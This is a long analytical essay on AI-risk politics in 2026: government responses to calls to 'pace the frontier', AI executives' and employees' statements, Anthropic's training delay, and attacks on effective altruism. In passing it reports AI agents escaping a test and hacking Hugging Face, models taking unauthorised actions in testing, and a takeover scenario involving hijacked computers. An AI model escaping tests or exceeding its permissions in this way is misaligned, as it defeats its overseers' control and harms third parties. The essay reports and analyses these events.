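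The next day a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about Amodei's call. In Xinhua's English version, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he seems to dismiss the whole warning. The Chinese phrase translated as "fear-mongering" is closer to "spreading threat narratives". *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (吴 and 曹, 2026) also includes the reporter's question, which mentioned Amodei's view that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. Guo may therefore have been objecting to the idea that China is a threat at least as much as to the idea that AI is one.

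Two months later the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, printed a much stronger warning. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青原, 2026) first lists faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. It then says it is even more alarming that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", it adds, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. This passage covers much of the argument that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been making for twenty years.

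*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative an outlet. The same post adds that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers take the key term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The essay's recommendations are cautious. The author wants AI to stay under human control at all times while leaving industry room to experiment, and proposes that countries begin cooperating on easy subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The essay does not call for a slowdown, and much of it is about poor countries' lack of access to AI and American export controls.

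It is hard to show that any of this comes from effective altruism, though there is a plausible route. Bengio, Russell and senior Chinese scientists have met since 2023 in a series of dialogues that FAR.AI, a nonprofit with Open Philanthropy funding, helped to organise, and Zeng had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. But Chinese scientists were also thinking about superintelligence independently. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes one who argued, about a decade earlier, that machines able to improve themselves could surpass humans. He was hopeful about this, so Chinese scientists did not encounter the idea only as a warning.

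Chinese news reports also carry the warnings. A *Global Times* report from 10 September, translated by Cowhig (2026), cited the American outlet Axios on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. China's leaders may simply have been reacting to what AI systems did. Sheehan told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans fit every incident into a story about AGI they already believed, while China's political leaders judge new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". If he is right, the *Qiushi* essay is more likely a response to the year's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of tests, than to lobbying, though its vocabulary came partly from people the movement had supported.

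### How other governments answered the call to slow down

Von der Leyen gave the warmest official reply to Amodei's call, repeating the phrase "pace the frontier" in her annual address four days later, on 16 September 2026. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address* (Stanciuc, 2026) presented the speech as support for a slowdown, but the actual commitment was smaller. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists plans to bring the main companies together to discuss how Europe could support "ongoing industry efforts", and to work further with partner countries on testing models and giving early warning of danger.

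Europe also had less to lose than America from slowing frontier AI development. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) contrasts her new argument, that Europe can gain the most from frontier AI without developing it, with the line in 2025 that European AI was "essential to Europe's future independence". A government that has stopped trying to build the best models can easily support building them more slowly, and might even gain time to catch up.

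Miailhe wanted a slower AI race partly for a reason unrelated to extinction, which was to give governments time to work out how to share the benefits. He said representatives of developing countries had told him they were anxious about being pushed into the race while some were still building electricity and internet networks. But he thought the race could slow only if the United States and China agreed on what neither would do, because nobody else has much reason to hold back if one of them refuses.

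The United States and China agreed on a formal AI dialogue on 26 September, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and the US treasury secretary said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting adds little detail.

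Britain, which had started the international policy discussion, was divided. A parliamentary committee summoned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to an urgent hearing (Koopman, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*). On 23 September the AI minister, Narayan, assured the committee's chairman by letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" open (Narayan, 2026). A week later he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster (PoliticsHome, 2026, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*). By 12 October he was promising to take the companies' warnings "extremely seriously" and to legislate wherever necessary (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

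He had also argued that Britain did not need a law because it had effectively banned superintelligence already. He said it lacked the data centres to build one and its copyright law stood in the way of training one (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in the same article, thought this overstated the position, since a company that trains on unlicensed material mainly risks a civil lawsuit. British copyright law also would not stop a company from training a system in California.

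The prime minister, Andy Burnham, preferred an international approach and promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to develop a "new global code" for AI. On 7 December, after a week in which both Burnham and MI6 had issued warnings, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued that no one country could pass an AI law. According to Constantin (2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*), Reynolds feared that such a law might cut Britain off from the newest models. In 2023 Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over its planned AI law, but the EU passed the law the following year and OpenAI stayed.

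## How AI company staff and chief executives came to call for slower development, 2024 to 2026

Altman gradually moved away from the position he took at his first Senate appearance in 2023, when he recommended an agency to license the most capable models. At the May 2025 hearing, he warned against slowing American AI down and said it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing a powerful model. OpenAI had also changed. In May 2024 it dissolved the team to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power for research on controlling superhuman systems. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that some staff then complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from telling outsiders about "serious risks", and asked for protection from retaliation.

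After the Paris summit of February 2025, Anthropic urged governments to require companies to be open about their safety plans. Amodei kept warning of AI's dangers, and in January 2026 he published a long essay about them, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Lawfare noted that he often asked lawmakers in the essay to spare small companies that were not working at the frontier, and that he wanted the search for evidence of danger to be honest enough to find "evidence of a lack of danger" too.

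A month later, Anthropic weakened its responsible scaling policy, under which it had promised to stop training a model that reached a dangerous level of ability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic had replaced this promise with more flexible responses, and that an executive saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Such policies had always been weak because each company judged whether it had reached its own limit, and Anthropic had now changed the limit too.

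Amodei then asked the government for stricter rules than his company had just given up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared frontier models to aircraft, which can kill many people if badly designed. He wanted outside experts to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. His plan would let the government block the release of any model that failed. The plan was close to what Altman had proposed in 2023 and rejected in 2025. It was also stricter than the final version of SB 1047, the California bill that Anthropic had wanted softened in 2024.

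He explained the change by saying that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so an early law would probably have missed them. By 2026 Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.

### The employees' letter and a resignation

On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

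A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number of signatories later rose to 1,386. They wrote that their companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the "technical and governance tools" to slow everyone at once. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

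The signatories wanted to be able to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask anybody to slow down yet. That made the letter easy to support, like the one-sentence statement of 2023. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, and Mowshowitz recorded in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The companies' support is therefore weak evidence that they were willing to slow down. The staff's signatures are better evidence of worry, since the staff were building the systems and some went well beyond the agreed text. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, for example, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

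The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the quick objections, including that the industry was virtue signalling, that it was naive about China, and that it was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Katja Grace's game from 2022 suggests an answer to the last objection. In the game, the side that holds back alone gets the worst result, so asking for a joint arrangement while continuing to build need not be hypocritical. But a company with no intention of slowing down could use the same reasoning as a respectable excuse.

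That summer, Anthropic paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions during tests, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these measures were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions".

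On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward "at all costs" seemed absurd to anyone who had understood the stakes. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his departure. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported both the remark and the departure. Coxon said the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Colleagues publicly agreed with him, and by 10 September the Chinese press had reported their fears.

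### Nine hours on 12 September

The chief executives spoke on Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the sequence in New York time. Amodei published a 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m. An hour later Musk quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the essay's direction correct but said the details needed working through.

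Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls to slow down, but Musk had signed the pause letter in March 2023, before he built his own AI company, now called SpaceXAI. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

Political pressure may have encouraged them. The midterm elections were less than two months away, members of Congress were urging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

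Technology companies were divided. Satya Nadella of Microsoft sided with Amodei, but *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had dissented two days earlier. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told Axios that he worried more about power over AI becoming too centralised than about the specific risks others were discussing.

### Amodei's plan, and why it was not a pause

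In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that, since about that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of better AI, which could then speed it up further, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July break-in. He thought a more capable group of agents, equally misaligned, might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, using a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that companies should act as if the incident had happened to them.

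He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, examine how it trains its models, and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, and Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that OpenAI did too.
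2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's, and find ways to verify that everyone keeps to it.

The third step limits the second. Amodei wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. He hoped that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well.

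He also argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive anyone much, so studying these dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The anonymous AI company researcher in the EA Forum's pause debate had made a similar case for waiting. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but David Manheim had argued in the same debate that the time could also be used to negotiate treaties and set up regulators. Three years later, Amodei and more than a thousand other signatories complained that the world still had no tools for slowing AI down, which governments could have started building in 2023.

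Unlike the six-month halt that FLI requested in 2023, pacing never requires companies to stop training. They take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. "Progress will still seem fast," he wrote. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A breach of pacing is hard to detect because nobody can observe how fast a company would have gone without its promise to slow down, whereas anyone with access to its computers can tell whether it has stopped a training run.

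### Washington's answer and the antitrust suit

Donald Trump refused to back a slowdown. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports that he saw it as a threat to America's lead over China. But his administration had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June, according to Parekh. It also came to accept part of Amodei's first step. In November, Amodei wrote that the new White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated something similar to his embedded evaluators for the whole industry, and he praised the administration for setting up a hotline with China to report incidents.

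The second step raised a problem under competition law. If rival companies agree to improve their products more slowly, customers lose the benefits of competition, whatever the companies' reasons. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September on roughly this theory, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The four men had not announced any shared limit, so their public statements alone look like weak evidence of an agreement.

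Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is understandable, since a waiver for safety talks could also cover talks aimed at keeping profits up. But if the companies can't talk, each can truthfully say it doesn't know whether the others would slow down. The employees had said this competitive pressure was why no company slowed down alone.

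### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five elements for an American law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on self-improvement, and the pacing of frontier development. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep releasing models.

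Amodei also announced Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

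The delay looks much smaller when measured by how long it postpones dangerous capabilities worldwide. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled a median postponement of 2 to 3 days. The estimate is presumably so low because Anthropic's competitors carried on, as did its own smaller experiments. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how much the waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

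| Measure | Status | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining | Under way | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait before using each new model in capabilities research | Adopted by Anthropic | 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | Proposed for a law | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |

In the model, each waiting period delays superintelligence by more than twice its own length. The delay isn't longer because researchers keep working with their best existing AI model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Even the 60-day rule would delay superintelligence by only about a third of a year, well short of the year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. These figures depend on one group's model of how fast AI will improve itself, but the true delay from the 60-day rule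 would have to be about three times the estimate to reach even one year.

Lifland thought the proposals were a step in the right direction but wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, because making superintelligence safe would probably take many years. Häggström criticized Amodei more bluntly, comparing him after the September essay to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 50. After the November essay, he revised the offer to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

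Others wondered if the delay was real. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a trick after such a public announcement. Embedded evaluators could help settle such questions if Anthropic let them report on its training schedule.

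### Belief, marketing or regulatory capture

In 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei warned of extinction without accepting any limit on their own companies. By the end of 2026 Amodei had accepted some limits before any law required them, which is better evidence that he believed the warning. But the limits were small, and Anthropic had dropped a much larger one in February.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, which went ahead on 19 November. Altman does better on this test, although Karpf doubts his sincerity, because Altman delayed OpenAI's sale and cited safety. But Anthropic was also beating OpenAI commercially, which gave OpenAI another reason to wait.

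A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used invented odds to explain how a sincere person could keep building AI. Suppose you think things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if your company develops the technology quickly, but only 60 per cent if a competitor does. Stopping on your own would then make the world more dangerous, though you might still want everyone to slow down together. This describes Amodei's position quite well. But the head of every AI company can believe that their own company offers the better odds.

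Amodei's own account of Anthropic's purpose depends less on winning. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that competitors copy the speed as well as the care, which is not worth it if Anthropic's standard of care is still inadequate.

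Altman's motives are harder to infer. He asked for licences when senators were considering them, opposed requiring government approval when Washington had turned against regulation, and called for pacing after his own company's agents had hacked another firm. He said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". His changes of position could be responses to events or to politics, although in September 2026 he was at least disagreeing with the president.

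Marketing explains some of the timing. The Decoder, reporting on the June essay, noted that Anthropic had filed draft paperwork for its share sale early that month and had just released a new model, Claude Fable 5. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai sees Anthropic's talk of safety as a long effort to strengthen its market position. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, to $98.85, when Amodei announced the training delay (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). A one-day rise doesn't show that investors liked the warning, and they had little to fear from the delay if it was as small as the forecasters thought.

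The marketing theory fits the content of the warnings less well. An advertiser would emphasize the product's power, but Amodei also reminded readers that his own company's models had caused incidents similar to OpenAI's. The theory fits the staff's warnings even less well. Coxon left a company that was about to sell shares, and he had no obvious product to promote.

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, made the charge of regulatory capture most loudly. Late on 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they refused, he wrote, their call would be one more attempt at regulatory capture, or an "election-season psyop". Anthropic partly met the dare with an announcement on 30 November, almost four weeks after the midterms and too late to influence them. But the 14-day wait it adopted was less than a quarter of the at least 60 days it wanted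 the law to require.

Karpf's version of the charge is more careful. He argues that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which would like the government to make competitors adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors are backed by the government's power to punish. Karpf notes that Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if evaluators earn much less than Anthropic's staff, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. METR, the evaluator Amodei suggested, comes from the same small community,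 since it began as ARC Evals, whose parent organization took money from Open Philanthropy.

Amodei's proposals answer some of these objections. He wanted a law to require the evaluators, which would supply the official backing that Karpf finds missing, though it would not settle who pays them. In November he opposed using a federal law to stop states from passing stricter ones, and wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm even if they had obeyed the rules. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite on both points. A computing threshold would also exempt most newcomers. But Amodei supported tighter controls on chip sales to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's strongest competitors as well as the Chinese government, which he says he fears.

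The 2026 record is therefore stronger evidence than the 2023 record that the executives, or at least Amodei, believe their own warnings, and it weakens the simple version of the charge of regulatory capture. Karpf's complaint that the industry is still supervising itself remains unanswered. Anthropic will itself judge whether it has made enough progress on safety and security, and Amodei has said the training delay will run past January if it has not.

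## How effective altruism became a political target, 2023 to 2026

Sacks's September 2026 charge of regulatory capture was more than three years old. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a version of it on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, in an essay arguing that AI would save the world. He divided the people alarmed about AI into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers" (SiliconANGLE, 2023), terms from Prohibition, when Baptists wanted alcohol banned on principle and bootleggers made money from the ban. His argument therefore allowed that many people who warned about AI were sincere, a concession that later attacks mostly dropped.

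### The accelerationist case

Accelerationists think people should develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation. Some call themselves effective accelerationists, a name that mocks effective altruism. Techdirt, which is critical of the movement, names Guillaume Verdon as a leader and sums up the message as "accelerate or die". The best-known statement of the view, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), claims that a "demoralization campaign" against technology has run for six decades under various names, and lists "existential risk" first among them.

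The manifesto's moral argument is that any slowdown in AI will cost lives, because AI could help doctors find cures and prevent car crashes. Andreessen calls such deaths "a form of murder". He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, which would mean that nearly all the gains from faster AI go to other people.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about one in 1,300. If AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be about one in 133. So the argument against delay works only if the danger is very small or delay does little to reduce it.

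Andreessen thinks the danger is very small. In his June essay, Andreessen (2023) described AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". But the alignment problem is about whether people can keep control of AI, and owning it doesn't ensure that they can.

The second argument is about China. According to Slashdot's *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers'*, Andreessen thought the real risk was failing to pursue AI "with maximum force and speed" while China developed it for authoritarian uses. Amodei shares much of this fear, and he and Andreessen differ mainly over whether AI itself is dangerous enough to justify giving up any of America's lead for safety.

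Andreessen also objects to concentrated control. In the manifesto, he borrows Friedrich Hayek's point that no central planner can know enough to run an economy, and he names regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels as enemies. A licensing agency would let a few officials and companies decide who may build a technology that everyone will need. I think this is the best of the three arguments, and people with quite different politics, such as Deborah Raji, have made it too. It is weaker against a law that puts duties only on the largest companies.

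Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) complained that Andreessen's manifesto ignored or belittled evidence of the harm technologies do. He also had money at stake, since his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies.

### Sacks accuses Anthropic

The argument entered government with Sacks, who had become Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On 14 October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. He was answering Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had just shared an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House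 Target*). In Andreessen's terms, Sacks was accusing Anthropic of being a bootlegger, using safety concerns to seek regulation that would benefit it.

Sacks had some grounds for complaint. Anthropic had opposed a Republican attempt to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and had supported SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047 that California enacted two weeks before his post. But SB 53's main duties apply to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which few start-ups have. His claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" is also hard to reconcile with its efforts to soften SB 1047 in 2024.

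Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that the investor Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, also defended the company.

The next month Sacks extended the accusation from one company to the whole movement. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. He counted Bankman-Fried among its backers, although Bankman-Fried's foundation had collapsed three years earlier.

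Donors did fund some of the coverage, though. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism was paying the salaries of reporters at outlets including Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian. Tarbell's donors included Open Philanthropy, FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Readers of those reporters' stories on AI risk had good reason to want to know this. The funding does not show that donors chose the stories, and it explains little of the public's anger, much of which was about data centres and jobs.

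### The Pentagon dispute

In a contract dispute in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and some early court rulings favoured the company while others favoured the government.

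Forlini reports that Hegseth blamed the movement by name, accusing it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". A person can support both of Anthropic's limits without believing in extinction risk or longtermism. Civil liberties groups had opposed mass surveillance for decades, and many people who have never heard of effective altruism want a human to decide whom a weapon kills. A company might be wrong to set such limits on a military customer, but that objection doesn't depend on its founders' philosophy.

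### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The attacks became a campaign in mid-September 2026, just after Amodei's essay on pacing. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", promising that the United States would stay dominant in AI. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". A month later the administration's new Super Intelligence Force asked Michael to set up a system for reporting AI incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. The force also commissioned a report on risks that included one of the movement's main worries, the control of AI models.

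Forlini suggests that Trump and other opponents of regulation were trying to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. Effective altruists made a convenient target. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70 per cent of respondents leaned left, three-quarters were white and the average age was 32. If the campaign was meant to calm the public, it hadn't worked by late September, when a Politico poll found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But the campaign was only days old, and the public had also just heard the chief executives' warnings.

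That week a memo attacking the movement circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote it. The memo says that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. It calls the ties between Amodei, his sister Daniela and her husband, Karnofsky, "The Anthropic knot".

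Those ties are real, and Open Philanthropy had disclosed most of them in 2017. "Pipeline" is also a reasonable word for the grants, fellowships and career advice that brought people into AI safety. But MacAskill and Ord, not Amodei, founded the movement, and training people to work on a danger is not evidence that anyone invented it.

The rest of the memo relies on association. It says the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The first phrase has some basis, because effective altruists count a foreigner's wellbeing equally with a citizen's, and a politician who puts Americans first can fairly object. The phrase about future people exaggerates a view that only some effective altruists hold. The memo then adds abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without directly tying any of them to Amodei, and mentions Bankman-Fried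 without connecting him to these issues. A reader could easily conclude that Amodei held all these views and was involved in the fraud.

Some people outside Trump's circle also disliked the movement. An anonymous Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe "is crazy. And it's dangerous", and also dismissed what they say about AI safety. Other Democrats, such as Nancy Pelosi, had openly opposed SB 1047.

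### Did effective altruists coordinate the slowdown campaign?

The most detailed accusation came from the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Wang claims that a network of donors, nonprofits and politicians exploited OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, the employees' letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

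Most of the links concern the letter. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, and Wang connects both to effective altruism.

| Link | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Guidelight and Encode gave the letter organisational support | Practical help, which the organisers disclosed |
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode | Funding of one organiser by Jaan Tallinn's grant programme |
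| Page Hedley of Guidelight has used the EA Forum since 2015 and spoke at a 2016 EA conference | Long acquaintance with the movement |
| Hedley was a director in 2024–25 at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from FTX's foundation | A past job; the foundation had collapsed before Hedley's time there |
| Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, funded mostly by Coefficient Giving | A current tie to a grantee, but not funding for Guidelight |
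| Steven Adler of Guidelight worked at the Roots of Progress Institute | A past job at a group that promotes technological progress |
| Adler gave to a political committee funded mainly by Public First, which gets most of its money from Anthropic | Shared politics; the money came from Adler |

Only the Encode link shows a funder from the movement's circle paying an organiser. Wang connects Guidelight to the movement through its leaders' careers and donations. None of these links shows a funder telling either group what to do. A letter with more than a thousand signatories has to be coordinated, but the organisers said who they were. OpenAI also helped with the wording, and its president was then one of the largest donors to the campaign against AI regulation. The signatories asked for the means to slow AI down if necessary, which is less than Wang says they asked for.

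Wang also points to Congress. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to require a kill switch for AI systems, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act. Anthropic is the second-largest source of Lieu's campaign money and the largest source of Obernolte's, although such rankings usually include gifts from a company's employees. The funding is a fair reason to watch both men's votes, but it is poor evidence that anyone planned the response in advance. Obernolte was amending an existing bill, and Lieu cited a break-in that OpenAI's agents had carried out.

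In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued in September that Coxon was a committed "doomer" before he joined either OpenAI or Anthropic, and that a network of allies helped him time and publicise his exit. This may be partly right. People who resign in public often plan it, and Coxon's earlier beliefs make his departure weaker evidence that something he saw at Anthropic had alarmed him. But Goertzel grants that the fear "seems heartfelt", and Coxon left two months before his shares vested, giving up money that someone interested only in publicity would probably have waited for.

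### The money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides also paid to elect their allies, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wanted light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). WYSU (2026) reported that the group had raised a little over $75 million by June, so nearly all of it came from three households.

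Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards, relied heavily on Anthropic for funding. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the company gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. That condition seems unlikely to have covered every gift, since Anthropic was the nonprofit's main funder and the nonprofit supplied most of the money for Public First's Democratic super PAC.

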